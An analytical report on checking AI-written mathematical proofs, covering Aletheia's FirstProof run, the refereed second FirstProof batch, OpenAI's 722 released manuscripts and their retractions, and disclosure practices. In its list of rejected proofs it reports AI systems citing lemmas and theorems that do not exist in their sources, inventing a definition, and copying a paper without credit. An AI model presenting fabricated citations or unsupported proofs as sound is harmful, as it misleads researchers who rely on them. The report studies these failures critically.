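In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of Aletheia with different underlying models. After the agent graded its own proofs, Gemini 3 Deep Think reviewed each one under a separate prompt. It rejected one proof as wrong, passed ten, and marked two as fixable and revised them. This left 12 proofs, two for each of six problems. Experts judged nine of them correct, although two of seven experts disputed one of these. Of the other three, one was critically flawed, one was inadequate, and one was based on a misreading of the question.

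The published result of six problems solved out of ten counts the better of the two proofs for each problem, which the team chose using its own expertise. Someone who ran only one version would have received either four or five correct proofs out of six, depending on the version, without knowing which proofs to trust.

The critically flawed proof, for Problem 7, contains the false rule about the Euler characteristic that the simpler graders later missed in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*. The reviewing prompt had marked this proof as fixable, so it had detected some fault, but possibly not the fatal error, which survived the revision.

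Problem 7 also took about ten times as much computation as anything the team had seen before, partly because the drafts needed more rounds to get past Aletheia's grader. The selection effect can be strongest in long searches like this. Still, a long search can produce a correct proof, as the other version's did for Problem 7.

Aletheia did far better on First Proof than on the Erdős problems, with three faulty acceptances out of 12 instead of 187 out of 200. Feng and colleagues credit improvements to the agent and its models. But the solver was probably also right more often to begin with, because every First Proof question had a solution of at most five pages, whereas nobody knew how hard the remaining Erdős problems were. The two results therefore don't show how much of the difference came from a better grader and how much from easier problems.

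OpenAI published attempts at all ten questions. Based on expert feedback, it says in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that at least five have a high chance of being correct. It had also thought its proof for Problem 2 was likely correct, but withdrew that judgement after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. It does not say what the error was.

This is a less direct test of machine grading because people were involved throughout. ChatGPT helped check the proofs, while staff suggested strategies worth retrying and, for some problems, picked the best of several attempts. The wrong judgement on Problem 2 shows that people do not make a loop reliable unless they know the subject well enough to find the error.

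### Thirty referees and 39 submissions

The first batch was hard to check. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, said in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that the proofs contained mistakes no human who understood the words would make. For a second batch in May and June 2026, the organisers ran the AI systems themselves, gave them no human help, and recruited 30 expert referees who did not know which system had written which proof.

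Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, publish a verdict on each of the 39 submissions. A submission passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, meaning corrections so routine that the referee would not need to see them. The verdicts add up as follows:

| System | Passed | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
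| ProofCouncil | 6 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 5 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, one call per problem | 5 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil, the UCLA harness and Momus are programs by academic teams that make many model calls per problem. The first two run mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, so comparing them with that model alone shows what the extra calls can add. The UCLA harness solved the same five problems as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone, at about 41 times the cost. ProofCouncil returned nothing on Problem 6 because of a technical failure, so *ProofCouncil* (2026) compares the systems on the other nine problems. ProofCouncil solved six of these and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone solved four. One of the two extra solutions, to Problem 5, impressed the referees with an approach that differed from the human one. Ten problems are too few to rank the systems, and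 Momus is harder to compare because it used a different model and timeouts corrupted its run.

Abouzaid and colleagues do not record which of the 22 failed submissions the systems' own graders had approved, so the 22 cannot all be counted as wrong acceptances. At least five contained a statement that they were incomplete, although one of these then continued as if the problem were solved.

The other rejections show what a wrong acceptance can look like in research. Referees repeatedly found that the proofs treated routine steps in great detail and hurried over the hardest one. Often a citation took the place of the missing argument:

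- **Problem 3.** ChatGPT and the UCLA harness both relied on two lemmas that do not appear in the cited sources. Referees found a counterexample to one of the UCLA lemmas.
- **Problem 4.** ChatGPT quoted a theorem practically equivalent to the problem and attributed it to a paper by the problem's author. The paper contains no such theorem.
- **Problem 5.** ChatGPT had to show that a random process has at most one long-run distribution. It cited a result as if it held for every starting point, but the result holds only for almost every one, and the whole difficulty lay in that difference.
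- **Problem 10.** Momus invented a definition of the property it was supposed to prove.

A grader that reads only the text could miss any of these errors. A non-specialist would struggle to find the one in Problem 5 even with the source at hand. Conjecture extraction could have exposed the false lemma in Problem 3, but it would have helped little with Problem 4, because a solver asked to prove the invented theorem would face the original problem again.

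Referees were told to pass any comprehensible and correct proof, however bad its citations, so a paper that passed was not necessarily fit to publish. One of ProofCouncil's passing solutions followed a recent paper almost line by line in places, even copying the labels in its diagrams, without citing it. Both referees objected, and a human author would probably have been rejected immediately. The organisers planned a third batch for August to October 2026.

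### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

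The first errors came to light within a day of OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts, and the company withdrew three of them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A wrong sign invalidated an argument in one paper, and the other two were withdrawn because they were related to it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the mistakes, while OpenAI credits its own audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

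Three withdrawals out of 722 is about 0.4%, but the actual error rate may be higher because this counts only errors found by the second day. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs that lack a Lean version, which are more than half of the total.

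The referees for the second batch of First Proof spent two days together on 39 submissions, or about 60 days of expert time. At that rate, checking the 722 manuscripts would take about 1,100 days of expert time. It could take longer, because those referees could compare several solutions to the same problem with a known one. Poor writing also makes the manuscripts harder to check. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them to him.

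Asking another model is much quicker than expert review, but it does little to settle whether a proof is correct. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the best-known results. The model called it "a serious hallucination" that nobody should cite without a complete expert audit. Graders often wrongly accept or reject proofs, so an expert needs to confirm this rejection just as they would an acceptance. However, the research institute Epoch AI credits the release with solving many of the Erdős problems on which it tests models.

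A Lean proof reduces how much experts have to read, but they still have to check that it matches the written argument. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize, together with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks that the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, the Lean proof supports the theorem but doesn't show that the written argument is correct.

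The second claim, from late October, was that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which is part of another prize problem. OpenAI gave the 1,147-page manuscript to a committee of physicists, who later released it along with the Lean code. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a critical blog post, says the committee's assessments of the main result mostly check that the code matches the claims made in words. An earlier post on the same blog, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, objects that OpenAI proved only "weak existence", which the official description of the prize problem excludes. A proof of weak existence shows that a series of approximations has some limit, without establishing that the limit has the required properties. This is one critic's view, but if it is right, the claim fails in the same way as the 50 Erdős answers that were correct but did not answer the intended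 question.

### What carries over to other work

Nearly all of this evidence on research results comes from mathematics. The earlier experiments with short programs and essays also compared a checker's verdicts with an outside standard, but the tasks were much smaller. How far the lessons apply to other work therefore depends on what that work has in common with mathematical research.

When an exact test decides whether work is accepted, the system's own judgment of that work hardly matters. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes Aria, a group of model agents that proved all 4,257 lemmas in four modules of Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs. The run took about 16 days without human help, and only the Coq proof assistant (now called Rocq) could accept a proof. The result shows how well the agents could satisfy an exact checker, but it does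 not show whether they could have judged the proofs themselves.

Even a partial test can remove many errors before a model judges anything. *At the Limits of Computability* (2026) studies Turing machines, simple abstract computers, and has a model guess the rules that govern how each machine behaves. The same model writes and grades an informal proof only for guesses that correctly predict every recorded step. A grader of scientific work in other fields could likewise rerun the analysis before reading the interpretation.

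Splitting work into separate claims, as with lemmas, also helps in programming, where an engineer can test one function at a time. A policy recommendation may be much harder to divide, because its conclusion can depend on how the considerations are weighed together. Checking each claim separately would then miss that weighing, which is the most doubtful judgement.

Wrong acceptances also differ in how much harm they do. If a program fails harmlessly and its owner can restore the old version, a loop that is usually right may be good enough. The sign error in OpenAI's release was more serious because two other papers depended on the same construction. Work that many later results will depend on justifies more checking, even when the chance of an error is the same.

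### What developers should disclose

The number of problems attempted, including failures, matters most. In a hypothetical example, a model correctly solves 350 problems, and its grader accepts all of these solutions plus wrong solutions to 5% of the problems the model can't solve. If the developers tried 400 problems, they would publish two or three wrong results, less than 1% of the total. If they tried 4,000, they would publish about 180 wrong results, a third of the total. A reader who sees only the published results can't tell which of these happened.

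In August 2026, OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, whose proofs its staff had helped to formalise in Lean. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems it had tried without success. The October release did include statistics on attempts, but Sutherland argues that OpenAI should also publish the problems its model failed to solve. Those problems would show what kinds of question the model fails on, which can't be learned from a total.

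Developers should state exactly how many gradings a solution had to pass, how many runs the program could make, and whether a person chose among the results. Readers could easily misread Aletheia's score on First Proof if its developers had not explained that they picked one of two proofs for each problem. Developers should also say whether the solver and grader are the same model and what the grader could see. These two facts help readers judge which errors the grader was likely to miss, though they do not establish whether a verdict is right.

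Readers need to know what share of the accepted results experts checked, how they chose those results, and what they checked in each. Comparing a Lean statement with the original question is a different check from reading the proof. The choice of results matters because those that attract readers may not be typical. A random sample avoids this and takes much less time than reading everything. If experts checked 60 randomly chosen manuscripts out of 722 and found no errors, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 20 of the manuscripts were wrong, provided they would have noticed any errors. In the Erdős survey, where mathematicians checked every accepted answer, a sample of 20 would almost certainly have revealed the problem.
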